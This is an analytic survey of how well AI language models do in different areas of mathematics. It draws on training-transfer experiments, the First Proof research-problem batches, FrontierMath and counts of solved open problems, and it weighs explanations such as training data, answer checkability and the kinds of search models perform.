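In most of the other settings, the model solved almost none of the unusual problems before or after training. In one, a set of geometry problems about circles, its score rose by 10 points. When Sun and colleagues read its solutions, they found it was still using the method it had practised and had succeeded only on the simplest variants.

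### Geometry training and general mathematics

In *Milestones over Outcome*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that can also read images, on only 256 plane geometry problems. Its score then rose from 26.5% to 38.6% on a set of AMC contest problems and from 59.2% to 63.2% on MATH-500. Neither set is specifically about geometry.

Chen and colleagues rewarded the model for its intermediate steps as well as its final answer. They started from proofs that a program had verified and turned each step into a question with a numerical answer. For example, a step showing that two line segments are equal becomes a question about the ratio of their lengths, and the answer is 1. The model answered the whole series, and its reward was the share it got right.

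The same 256 geometry problems produced less transfer without this way of scoring. When the team rewarded only the final answer, the AMC score was 31.3% instead of 38.6%, and the MATH-500 score was 61.2% instead of 63.2%. When the team trained a smaller model with 3 billion parameters using only that reward, its MATH-500 score fell slightly, from 57.0% to 56.6%.

The size of the headline gain on the AMC is uncertain. The percentages fit 22 and 32 correct answers out of 83. If the results before and after training have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. The 4-point gain on MATH-500 is just inside its margin of error. However, the team trained models of two sizes with two reinforcement learning methods, and both scores rose in all four cases, so some improvement is likely.

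It is unclear how much of this gain is transfer out of geometry, because the AMC and MATH-500 both include geometry problems and Chen and colleagues don't give the scores by subject. But if the model had mainly learned geometry, its scores should have risen most on geometry tests, and the gains on six other geometry tests averaged only about 4 points, no more than on MATH-500. It seems more likely that the model learned to work through a chain of steps without losing track, which helps with most kinds of problem.

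### When a geometry mistake is an algebra mistake

Training in algebra may improve performance in other subjects because their problems often involve solving an equation. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read three small models' solutions to difficult problems from the MATH benchmark and choose the missing skills from a list. Solving equations and other basic algebra were among the skills most often missing for all three models.

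In one of their examples, a circle passes through the two foci of the ellipse kx² + y² = 1, where k is greater than 1, and touches the ellipse at two points on the x-axis. The task is to find k. The foci lie on the y-axis, √(1 − 1/k) from the centre, and the points on the x-axis are 1/√k from it. Since the circle passes through all four points, these distances must be equal, so 1 − 1/k = 1/k and k = 2.

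The model failed a geometry problem because of a mistake in school algebra. It reached an equivalent equation, then wrongly concluded that the equation was true for every k. He et al. mark the earlier geometry as correct, but the model had swapped the ellipse's long and short axes, which happens not to affect the answer. Labels like these help find common weaknesses, but they can miss errors.

The team then trained the models on problems that require the missing skills. In one version they chose the problems from MATH's training set, and in the other a language model wrote new ones. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training on the new problems raised the MATH score from 26.0% to 34.5%, while ordinary training on MATH raised it only to 27.0%.

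Scores improved in nearly all of MATH's seven subjects, with the largest gains in prealgebra, algebra and intermediate algebra. This fits the idea that stronger algebra helps elsewhere but doesn't prove it, because the training problems came from all seven subjects, or from a language model that had seen examples of them. The geometry score, for example, may have risen because of practice in geometry.

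### Mathematics and programming

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) reports the most extreme failure to transfer. The experiment was far larger than the others. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on either 3.2 million mathematics questions or 2.6 million programming questions, all with worked answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter models solved.

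| Fine-tuned on | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench V5 (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| Mathematics | 93.6 | 0.0 |
| Programming | 0.1 | 58.7 |

The other sizes show the same pattern. No model trained on one subject solved more than 0.4% of the problems in the other. Models with no earlier training on general text also scored zero in the other subject, which is less surprising because they had never seen that subject.

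For the models with earlier training, the near-zero scores probably exaggerate the loss of ability. MATH-500 answers counted as correct only if they were in a box, and programming answers only if they were in a marked block of code. When Hassid and colleagues accepted answers in any form, the original model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.2% to 61.8%. They don't report this score for the fine-tuned models. A model that had learned to answer every question with a program would score zero in mathematics even if it could still solve the problems. It would be no more useful to someone who wanted an answer than a model that had lost the ability, but it would be much easier to repair.

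Even so, the result shows that a correlation between two skills is not enough to infer that training in one improves the other. A model here gained 89 points on MATH-500 but lost all its points in programming, although Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis implied a correlation of 0.81 between contest mathematics and programming. A high correlation can arise without such transfer if developers train the same models on both, as the "contingent" explanation of general capability suggests.

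Developers usually mix the two subjects in training, which Hassid and colleagues leave for future work. Their experiment also omits the reinforcement learning that normally follows fine-tuning. It shows what happens when a developer trains a model very heavily on one subject alone, so it is a poor guide to models whose training continues to include both.

### What carries over

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the training differed in breadth as well as subject. Sun and colleagues used problems from one or two templates at a time, and the model became good at those templates. The fields in Kuang and colleagues' experiment contained thousands of varied problems from many sources. Hassid and colleagues' mathematics set was broader still, but its answers all had one form, so the training did nothing to preserve the model's ability to answer in other forms. Training on varied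 problems probably helps a model learn steps that are also useful in other domains, but a model trained on one form of answer may use that form even where it is wrong.

Algebraic manipulation is the most plausible of these shared steps. Algebra training helped in the other three fields, and equation-solving was a common cause of failure across subjects. But much of the benefit of that training also came from definitions, and practice with linear equations and common divisors made Sun and colleagues' model worse at two kinds of combined problem. Algebra training seems to help when a model would otherwise fail at the algebra.

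The ability to keep a long chain of steps in order may also carry over between areas of mathematics. That would explain why training on 256 geometry problems improved scores in general mathematics, and why rewarding the steps worked better than rewarding only the answer. The direct evidence is weak, since training raised the quality of written solutions, as graded by a language model, by only 2.3 points on the AMC and 2.2 on MATH-500.

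More checking does not always improve a model's answers. Sun and colleagues examined wrong answers from DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes long solutions and often rechecks them. For about 38% of its wrong answers on the easiest problems, R1 had first found the right answer and then replaced it.

Methods for a particular kind of problem carry over much less. The model that could find common divisors and roots did no better on a problem that required both ideas, and the model trained to reduce matrices became less likely to skip that step when it was unnecessary. A topologist has reason to worry, because her problems may need methods that algebra training doesn't cover, even if it teaches the algebra in those problems well.

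Even the largest gain from training in another field was modest compared with the differences between models. Algebra training raised the Qwen model's score on harder topology problems from 53.4% to 62.3%, while R1 scored 82.7% on the same set. To measure how much of a leading model's topology performance comes from training on other subjects, a developer would have to train two large models that differ only in whether their training includes topology problems, then compare their topology scores.

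## Research-level problems from different fields

The training experiments used small models. The leading models of 2026 solve nearly all contest problems in any subject, so tests of their breadth now rely on research-level problems. These problems arose in a mathematician's own research and are either still open or solved but unpublished. They are scarce, and some of the best-controlled tests include only one from each field.

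### How First Proof chose its problems

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from unpublished research. It has released three sets of ten problems, all in 2026. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents the first set, released in February, with questions from nine fields, including algebraic topology, symplectic geometry, representation theory and numerical linear algebra. Each question had a proof of about five pages, which the team kept encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions on any model.

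According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the models together solved at least six of the ten problems. Nobody graded the solutions formally, some were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped the models. Abouzaid and colleagues had considered ten questions too few for a benchmark. They noted that a typical mathematician might come up with only a few suitable questions a year.

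In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests for the June batch themselves. They asked for problems that need a nonstandard idea and have an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors first tried their problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The team dropped two other candidates that turned out to follow quickly from known results, then chose the ten to balance fields, difficulty and the contributors' locations.

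This procedure makes differences between fields harder to see. If models are better at combinatorics than at geometry, the preliminary test is more likely to remove an ordinary combinatorics problem than an ordinary geometry problem, and the combinatorics problem that remains will be unusually hard for its field. The limit on length also means that a field whose proofs usually run to 50 pages can be represented only by one of its short lemmas.

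Thirty expert referees, three for each problem, graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three of them read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or not worth saving. A mathematical correction counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could make it without anyone having to check the result. The editors then made one decision for each solution, and the top two categories counted as a pass.

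### Which problems the systems solved

OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three systems were harnesses from universities, meaning software that calls a model many times, divides up the work and checks the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and Moonshot, from UCLA, both ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

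| Field of the problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Rejected |
| Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Rejected |
| Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Rejected |
| Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Rejected |
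| Stochastic differential equations | Flawless | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Discrete probability | Minor | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Von Neumann algebras | Major | Rejected | Major | Rejected |
| Matroids and tropical geometry | Rejected | Major | Rejected | Rejected |
| Metric geometry | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| **Passed** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

The systems mostly failed on the same problems. Moonshot and ChatGPT passed the same five, which would have a 1-in-252 chance of happening if each had passed five of the ten at random. ProofCouncil gave no answer in lattice theory because of repeated errors on OpenAI's servers. On the other nine problems, each system passed every problem that any lower-scoring system passed. A single level of ability for each system and a single level of difficulty for each problem would be enough to produce that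 pattern. There is no reversal like the one between o1 and R1 in algebra and topology.

But three of the four systems share a base model, so they were unlikely to have opposite strengths. For the fourth, the Momus team reported that at least four calls showed signs of a fault that corrupted the runs. The table therefore mostly compares one model with itself in three settings, and provides little evidence on whether models from different developers fail in the same fields.

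Results depended on how the model was run. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, in stochastic differential equations and discrete probability, although it used the same model for most of its work. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own account, puts the cost of the single-prompt approach at about $12 per problem. The ProofCouncil system was far more expensive, and its unsuccessful attempt at the metric geometry problem alone cost $951. A model that seems unable to solve problems in a field from one prompt may be able to solve them if someone pays for more attempts and more checking.

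### What one problem can show about a field

The two problems with "geometry" as their main label had opposite outcomes. Richard Schwartz contributed the discrete geometry problem, about a folded version of the Möbius band. He had recently published a proof of a closely related conjecture, and the three successful systems all adapted that proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it. Larry Guth contributed the metric geometry problem. ChatGPT's solution cited a theorem almost identical to the statement to be proved, but the Guth paper it cited contains no such theorem.

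Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. The different outcomes may therefore be due more to which papers existed than to differences between the two kinds of geometry.

The topology problem was also not typical of topology. It involves determining whether a newly defined space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. Its contributor, Sucharit Sarkar, wrote that he and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove something similar, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found one. The effort people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to how well the systems would do on it. Two systems almost flawlessly solved the lattice problem, which had taken its two contributors four to five months of serious effort. Guth had needed only about two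 weeks for his problem, working on it a third of the time.

A partial solution can also earn a pass. In the probability problem, several coins each land heads with probability p and carry weights that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. This fails for three equal weights and p = 0.4, because at least two coins must land heads, and the probability of that is only 0.352. Mathematicians suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but the contributors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and for a family of fractions that seems to be new. The referees accepted this as a worthwhile partial answer.

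Even if each problem were typical of its field, one result would be weak evidence of how well a system performs in that field. After a single success, the 95% confidence interval for the system's true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, and after a single failure it runs from 0 to 97.5%. If a system can solve 70% of the problems in one field and 30% in another, testing it on one problem from each would rank the fields correctly only 49% of the time. It would solve both or neither 42% of the time, and in the remaining 9% it would solve only the problem from its weaker field.

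Ten research-level problems from different fields are better evidence of breadth than ten from a single field. If a system could solve every problem in half of all fields and none in the other half, it would solve at least nine out of ten problems from randomly chosen fields only about 1% of the time. Even a perfect score on ten problems from one field could not rule out such uneven ability.

### The same test four months later

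By October, a system had scored nine out of ten. First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems. The problems came from fields ranging from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics, and had known proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty referees graded correctness separately from exposition and citation, and a wrong answer could now score below zero. The totals in the table come from *From Solvers to Research* (2026), and the base models come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

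| System | Main base model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

ProofCouncil's result makes it unlikely that it fails across whole areas of mathematics, at least on problems with short proofs. Its overall success rate on such problems is uncertain (the Wilson interval is 60% to 98%). Its improvement since June is also hard to measure because both the problems and the scoring changed.

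Every problem in the third batch had a correct solution from at least one system, so a lower-scoring system must have solved the one that ProofCouncil missed. This differs from the second batch, where each system solved every problem that any lower-scoring system solved. The change could reflect a difference in strengths or just luck, since each system had a single run. MerLean was partly built on GPT-6 Astra but did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone, so a harness can also lower a score.

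*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that another harness, Ansatz, fully solved nine of the second batch's ten problems in September with GPT-5.6 Sol, including all three that every system had failed in June. Language models, rather than referees, judged its answers. For the metric geometry problem, Ansatz needed a second run and a strategy consultation that its operator forced. It had no web access, but First Proof had published the solutions in June, and a model trained since then could have seen them.

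The problems' relative difficulty for Ansatz also differed from what the June results, three months earlier, would have suggested. Ansatz used about 108 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on the discrete geometry problem, which three systems had passed, but about 25 and 27 million on the problems on matroids and von Neumann algebras, which none had passed. Token counts are a rough measure of difficulty because several copies of the model worked in parallel, but these counts suggest that June's failures were a poor guide to which problems would be hard for the next systems.

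### FrontierMath and its errors

FrontierMath has many more problems than First Proof. Its questions range from computational number theory and real analysis to algebraic geometry and category theory, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. A model can run code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program that a computer checks.

Scores on the benchmark were low in 2024. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and less than 70% seemed within their reach, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score by September 2026 at 94%.

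Between those two dates, Epoch found errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the June 2026 changes. In the base set, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43. Some problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 may have had wrong reference answers. Scores from before and after the revision aren't directly comparable.

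Errors on this scale would distort scores for individual fields even more than the total score, because each error counts for more in a smaller set of problems. If errors are more common in fields where answers are harder to check, those fields will also look harder for models than they are.

Epoch's page on the benchmark gives no scores by subject, and they can't be worked out from the total. A score of 94% on the base set would leave about 18 problems unsolved. These could be spread across all the subjects, or they could include every problem in several of the very small categories that Bowyer and colleagues noted in an earlier version. A model with that score would still be strong in most of what the benchmark covers, because 18 failures are too few to fill many large categories.

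### Solved problems without a count of attempts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the problems as coming from most broad areas of mathematics. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42%.

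The model made progress on roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems OpenAI gave it and fully solved about 6%. These rates cover mathematics as a whole, so comparing fields would require the number of problems attempted in each one, as an invented example shows.

| | Solved | Attempted (case 1) | Success rate | Attempted (case 2) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 40 | 800 | 5% | 200 | 20% |
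| Topology | 10 | 50 | 20% | 200 | 5% |

Suppose a model solves four times as many open problems in algebra as in topology. If it attempted 16 times as many problems in algebra, its success rate is four times higher in topology. If it attempted the same number in each field, its success rate is four times higher in algebra. A count of solved problems by field therefore doesn't show which field the model is better at, and it may mainly reflect where mathematicians have written down the most open problems in a form that someone can paste into a prompt.

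Counting only the Lean proofs would make the evidence more reliable, but it would worsen the comparison between fields because Lean suits some fields better than others. For example, one of the model's results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which Mathlib already defines, so the Lean statement takes only nine lines.

A score can also depend on whether unanswered problems count as failures. Siege submitted answers to only five of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch and got three right, which is 30% of the problems or 60% of its attempts.

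*FrontierMath Erdős* quotes a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." To avoid this difficulty, the benchmark fixes its list of problems in advance. The list has 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős or collected under his name, and each system gets a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

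*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) also reports how many problems were attempted. An AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences (9%). Its success rate was more than three times as high on the conjectures, but they may just be easier, and nothing suggests that the gap is due to a difference in field.

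Open problems add another complication, because a problem is no longer open once a model solves it. Thomas Bloom chose the 68 Erdős problems partly for their difficulty, and all of them were still open in August 2026, after AI systems had resolved several others. If developers concentrate on combinatorics for a year, most of the combinatorics problems that remain open will be ones that models have failed to solve. A test that uses those problems could then make combinatorics look like a weak field for models, even though they had done well in it.

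Even the number of problems AI has solved depends on how credit is assigned. Epoch AI counts a problem on its *open problems* list of 50 as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It left out one solution because its authors said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. Fields where mathematicians work closely with models will have more of these borderline cases, and could appear to have fewer AI solutions than fields where models work alone.

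### Famous problems and number theory

A list of well-known problems partly avoids selection bias because it includes problems whether or not a model has solved them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Resolving about a third of such a varied list is strong evidence that AI can now contribute to very hard mathematics. It is weaker evidence about particular fields, because the total would be the same whether the solutions were spread evenly or came mostly from two or three areas.

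Language models' results can vary widely within a single area, such as number theory. The Riemann hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which lie in a vertical strip of width 1, are all on the strip's centre line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Before October 2026, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing part of the strip. OpenAI's model then proved that there are none in the outer eighth on either side. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

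In another part of number theory, the search for elliptic curves of high rank has progressed in smaller steps. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to produce the rest by a standard construction, apart from a finite number of exceptions. The example above has rank 1, because all its solutions in fractions come from x = 3, y = 5. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

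Both cases count as successes for AI in number theory, but one is a proof that settled the most famous question in the field, while the other used a known method to improve a record and left the main question open. Someone who knew only that a model was "good at number theory" could not have predicted either. Nor could they have predicted GPT-5's results at a much lower level in 2025, when it did far better on one set of number theory problems than on another.

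Some of the most important results are also hard to assign to a single field. OpenAI's model resolved a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues list it under both number theory and computability, so anyone tabulating results by field would have to count it twice or choose one field arbitrarily.

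### Why use is not competence

Epoch AI found that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted on arXiv in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% of all the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

Comparing such percentages between subfields doesn't necessarily show where models are best at proving theorems. Mathematicians also use AI to search the literature, write code and check manuscripts, as Abouzaid and colleagues noted in February. A subfield that relies on computer experiments could have a high rate of use even if models rarely prove anything there. Authors in one area may also acknowledge help that those in another consider too minor to mention.

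Papers that credit AI also lack a denominator: they don't show how many questions the model was asked, because mathematicians don't usually publish the ones it got wrong. Suppose that 25% of papers in each of two subfields credit AI with an important step. The model may have given a useful answer to every second question in one subfield and to every fiftieth in the other, but the papers would look the same. A rise in acknowledged use is good evidence that many mathematicians find AI worth the trouble, but not that its answers are equally good across subfields.

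### Geometry and topology since 2025

In 2025, Kuang and colleagues found that models were weaker on average in geometry and topology than in algebra, although R1 was an exception in topology. Newer results don't support a general weakness in topology. Every system passed the topology problem in First Proof's second batch, including Momus, which passed nothing else. That problem was easy for its contributors once they looked for a counterexample, so passing it doesn't show that models are strong in topology. But the third batch also included topology, and each of that batch's ten problems was solved correctly by at least one system.

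The evidence from geometry is more mixed. The metric geometry problem was the only one in the second batch on which no system made substantial progress. Ansatz later solved it, but only after the extra run and the forced consultation. When Ansatz attempted the third batch with GPT-6 Astra, it solved nine problems but again failed on a geometric one, a problem about geodesic boundaries that another system had solved. Two hard problems are too few to establish a lasting weakness in geometry, particularly as the same harness solved the discrete geometry problem.

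AI has also resolved prominent conjectures in geometry. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebraic geometry. These results show that current models can solve some research problems in geometry. Neither result came with a count of failed attempts, so they don't show that models are now as reliable in geometry as in algebra.

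Only a possible weakness in some kinds of geometry therefore remains from the 2025 results, and no 2026 test has enough problems per field to measure it. The referees found one shortcoming in the systems' presentation. None of the solutions to the discrete geometry and topology problems in the second batch included a figure, although mathematicians in both areas rely on figures to follow a construction. A topologist may therefore have to draw the construction herself before she can check a correct proof.

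## Why models are stronger in some domains than in others

Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the public list of Erdős problems, told Physics World in 2026 that AI "seems to do a lot better at certain types of maths than others". Some of the measured differences may arise only because the test problems are harder in some domains, since nobody has matched the domains for difficulty. If some of the differences do reflect ability, what a user can infer from a score depends on their cause.

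If models are weak in topology because their training data contain little of it, a high algebra score does not show that a model will do well in topology, and the weakness should last until developers add more topology to the data. The cause could instead be that many topology problems are of a kind that models often get wrong in every field. Models should then also do badly on algebra problems of that kind, and a well-chosen algebra test could reveal the weakness.

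### The amount of training text

A model should find it easier to use a technique that appears in a thousand of its training proofs than one that appears in ten. If that explains the differences between domains, models should be weakest in the fields with the least training text, and adding text from those fields should improve their performance there.

Kuang and colleagues attribute the low scores in geometry and topology to training data. They examined the data used to train the open models they tested and report that both fields make up far too small a share of it. *CriticLean* (2025) reports that the 50 most frequent topics in one collection of Lean problems include about 203,000 problems in intermediate algebra and about 17,000 in Euclidean geometry.

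Such counts depend on how problems are labelled. In *Big-Math*, the largest domain under one of the two schemes is word problems, which mostly apply algebra, geometry or statistics and could equally have been labelled as such.

*FormalMATH* (2025) compares the training data of Goedel-Prover, a model that writes proofs in Lean, with the model's scores. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts passes Lean's check.

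| Domain | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Undergraduate algebra | 50.0 |
| Precalculus | 33.7 |
| High-school algebra | 17.5 |
| Calculus | 5.2 |
| Differentiation | 1.9 |
| Integration | 0 |
| Discrete mathematics | 0 |

In a sample of 200 training problems, algebra and applied mathematics made up 68%. Discrete mathematics, number theory and precalculus together made up less than 5%, or fewer than ten problems. The paper attributes the uneven scores to this imbalance. This explanation fits the scores for algebra and discrete mathematics, but precalculus was just as rare and has the second-highest score in the table.

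Precalculus uses a lot of algebra, so the model may have learned what it needed from algebra problems. Its performance would then depend on how much training text covers the necessary steps, regardless of how that text is labeled. This version of the explanation is more plausible but much harder to refute, because almost any good score can be attributed to related text somewhere in the training data.

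None of these comparisons varied the amount of text. A fine-tuning experiment by Kuang and colleagues comes closest to testing its effect. Training on several thousand topology problems raised a model's topology scores less than training on a similar number of algebra problems did. But a few thousand problems are very little compared with a model's original training data, so the experiment can't show what a large increase in topology text would do.

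### How easily a computer can check the answers

Developers can use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems if a program can score the model's attempts, but training is slow and expensive if only a specialist can judge them. Models should therefore improve fastest in fields where problems have short final answers or where Lean has good libraries, even if other fields have as much training text.

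Fields differ in how much a computer can check. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) automatically translated answers into Lean and searched for proofs. It produced valid Lean statements for about 66% of the answers in algebra, 49% in geometry and 28% in calculus and analysis. It found proofs for 23% to 31% in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but for only 19% in geometry and 5% in calculus and analysis.

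Gaps in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, are one reason. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 domains and could state only 298 of them in Lean. They found problems in Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces, that nobody can state or prove in Lean yet because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions and some standard results.

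These gaps may also lower the scores. The overall scores that Yuan and colleagues published are consistent with a total of 320 problems, not 298. For example, GPT-5.4's 10.62% is 34 out of 320. If the team counted problems without a Lean statement as failures, models would look weaker in fields with poor library coverage for that reason alone.

Low coverage can also result from weakness rather than cause it. A language model usually does the translating, and one that is bad at geometry will produce fewer usable Lean statements about it.

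*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some evidence against the checking explanation. One model trained on mathematics questions with a single correct answer and scored 79.8% on MATH-500. Another trained on 5,000 general chat prompts that had no reference answers, with a separate model rating the responses. Only 4.4% of those prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, but the model scored 79.2%, three problems fewer than the first model.

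The model apparently did not need checkable rewards in mathematics to reach that score. But MATH-500 covers school mathematics, which is very common in such models' earlier training data, so the rewards may have had little left to improve. They could matter much more in a field where the model is weaker.

Training experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest the same thing. Answers were equally easy to check in all six domains, but the model gained much less in geometry, where it had started lower, than on logic puzzles. Sun and colleagues conclude that prior familiarity with a domain strongly affects how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning. If they are right, the explanations based on training text and on rewards are compatible, because a model has to solve a problem occasionally before rewards can make the solution more likely.

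### Diagrams and symbols

People often solve a geometry problem by looking at a figure, while a language model works mainly with strings of symbols. Kuang and colleagues suggest that geometry problems need spatial reasoning even when the question is entirely in words. If so, models should struggle with problems that people usually picture, whatever the field is called. They should do poorly on circles and knots but well in algebraic geometry, where most of the work is symbolic. For topology, Kuang and colleagues suggest a different cause, a poor grasp of abstract structures, so spatial reasoning would explain only half of the pattern they found.

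Plane geometry has turned out to be one of the easier fields to automate. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that represents a figure in a specialized formal language, and its main version does not use images. A language model suggests extra points to add to the figure, and a separate program deduces what follows from them.

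*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on artificial geometry problems that grew harder as training went on. The model's score on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad rose steadily. Training on hard problems alone worked less well, because the model rarely solved one and so rarely earned a reward.

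Both systems suggest that models were weak at olympiad geometry because they lacked suitable training, not because they couldn't see diagrams. However, this kind of geometry is unusually easy to write in symbols, so the results don't show that a model can follow a construction in low-dimensional topology that a mathematician would explain with a drawing.

The wording of a problem affects performance even when the problem needs no diagram. Yuan and colleagues had experts reword 30 of their problems without changing the mathematics needed to solve them. One original asks for a proof that all the weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle. The new version asks for a proof that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points, which is another way to describe the same set. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the reworded versions. Part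 of the apparent difference between fields may therefore come from how familiar their usual wording is.

### What developers choose to work on

Developers decide which problems to buy, write and reward. If their choices explain the differences, each developer's models should have their own weak fields, and a weakness should disappear once the developer works on it. Both have happened to some extent. Among commercial models in 2025, OpenAI's o1 was the best at hard algebra and DeepSeek's R1 was the best at hard topology. The gap in mathematics associated with "Claudiness" had nearly closed by 2026.

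Developers also have a reason to prefer fields with public lists of open problems, because solving a listed problem attracts attention. David Anderson of Ohio State University, in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Such lists mainly affect where results appear, and they affect a model's ability only if developers also train it on similar problems.

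A developer who wants a model to be better at topology still has to give it more topology text, better rewards or a more convenient way of writing the problems. Developers' choices therefore explain why these other causes are stronger in some fields than in others, and evidence that the choices matter isn't evidence against any of those causes.

### Gowers's argument about search

The kind of problem may predict a model's success better than the field does. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved involved finding an example or a counterexample. Two were on OpenAI's list: the first non-sofic group, an infinite group of a kind that nobody had known to exist, and a construction that gave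 a much larger lower bound in Ramsey theory, a part of combinatorics. He also named the counterexamples to the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures.

One might conclude that models have a talent for statements that begin with "there is". Gowers rejects this, because the logical form of a statement doesn't settle whether mathematicians would call it an example. He compares two famous results:

- Vinogradov: there is a number N such that, for every odd n above N, there are three primes that add up to n.
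- Gluskin: there is a positive constant c such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional normed spaces at a distance of at least cn from each other.

A normed space is a space with a rule for measuring length, and the distance between two normed spaces describes how much a linear map from one to the other must distort lengths. Vinogradov's and Gluskin's statements both have the form "there is ... for every ... there are", but Vinogradov's is clearly a general theorem and Gluskin's an example. The hard part for Vinogradov was making the primes add up to exactly n. Getting the dimension right was trivial for Gluskin, who instead had to find two spaces so unlike each other, which he did by choosing them at random.

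Existence questions also come up in most proofs of general theorems. For example, to prove that no continuous deformation turns a sphere into the surface of a ring, a mathematician looks for a quantity that differs between them. A model that was especially good at existence statements would also be good at finding such quantities.

Gowers therefore looks for the explanation in how models search. They know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can keep searching after many failed attempts. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, also cites their knowledge as an advantage in *Mathematics and AI* (2026), noting that no human could absorb all past work in mathematics. Gowers lists eight ways to find an example and guesses which suit models with these strengths.

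| Way of finding an example | Gowers's guess about language models |
|---|---|
| Try the standard examples one by one | Well suited |
| Combine standard examples in standard ways | No clear guess |
| Leave the object open and add conditions as the argument needs them | Needs judgement |
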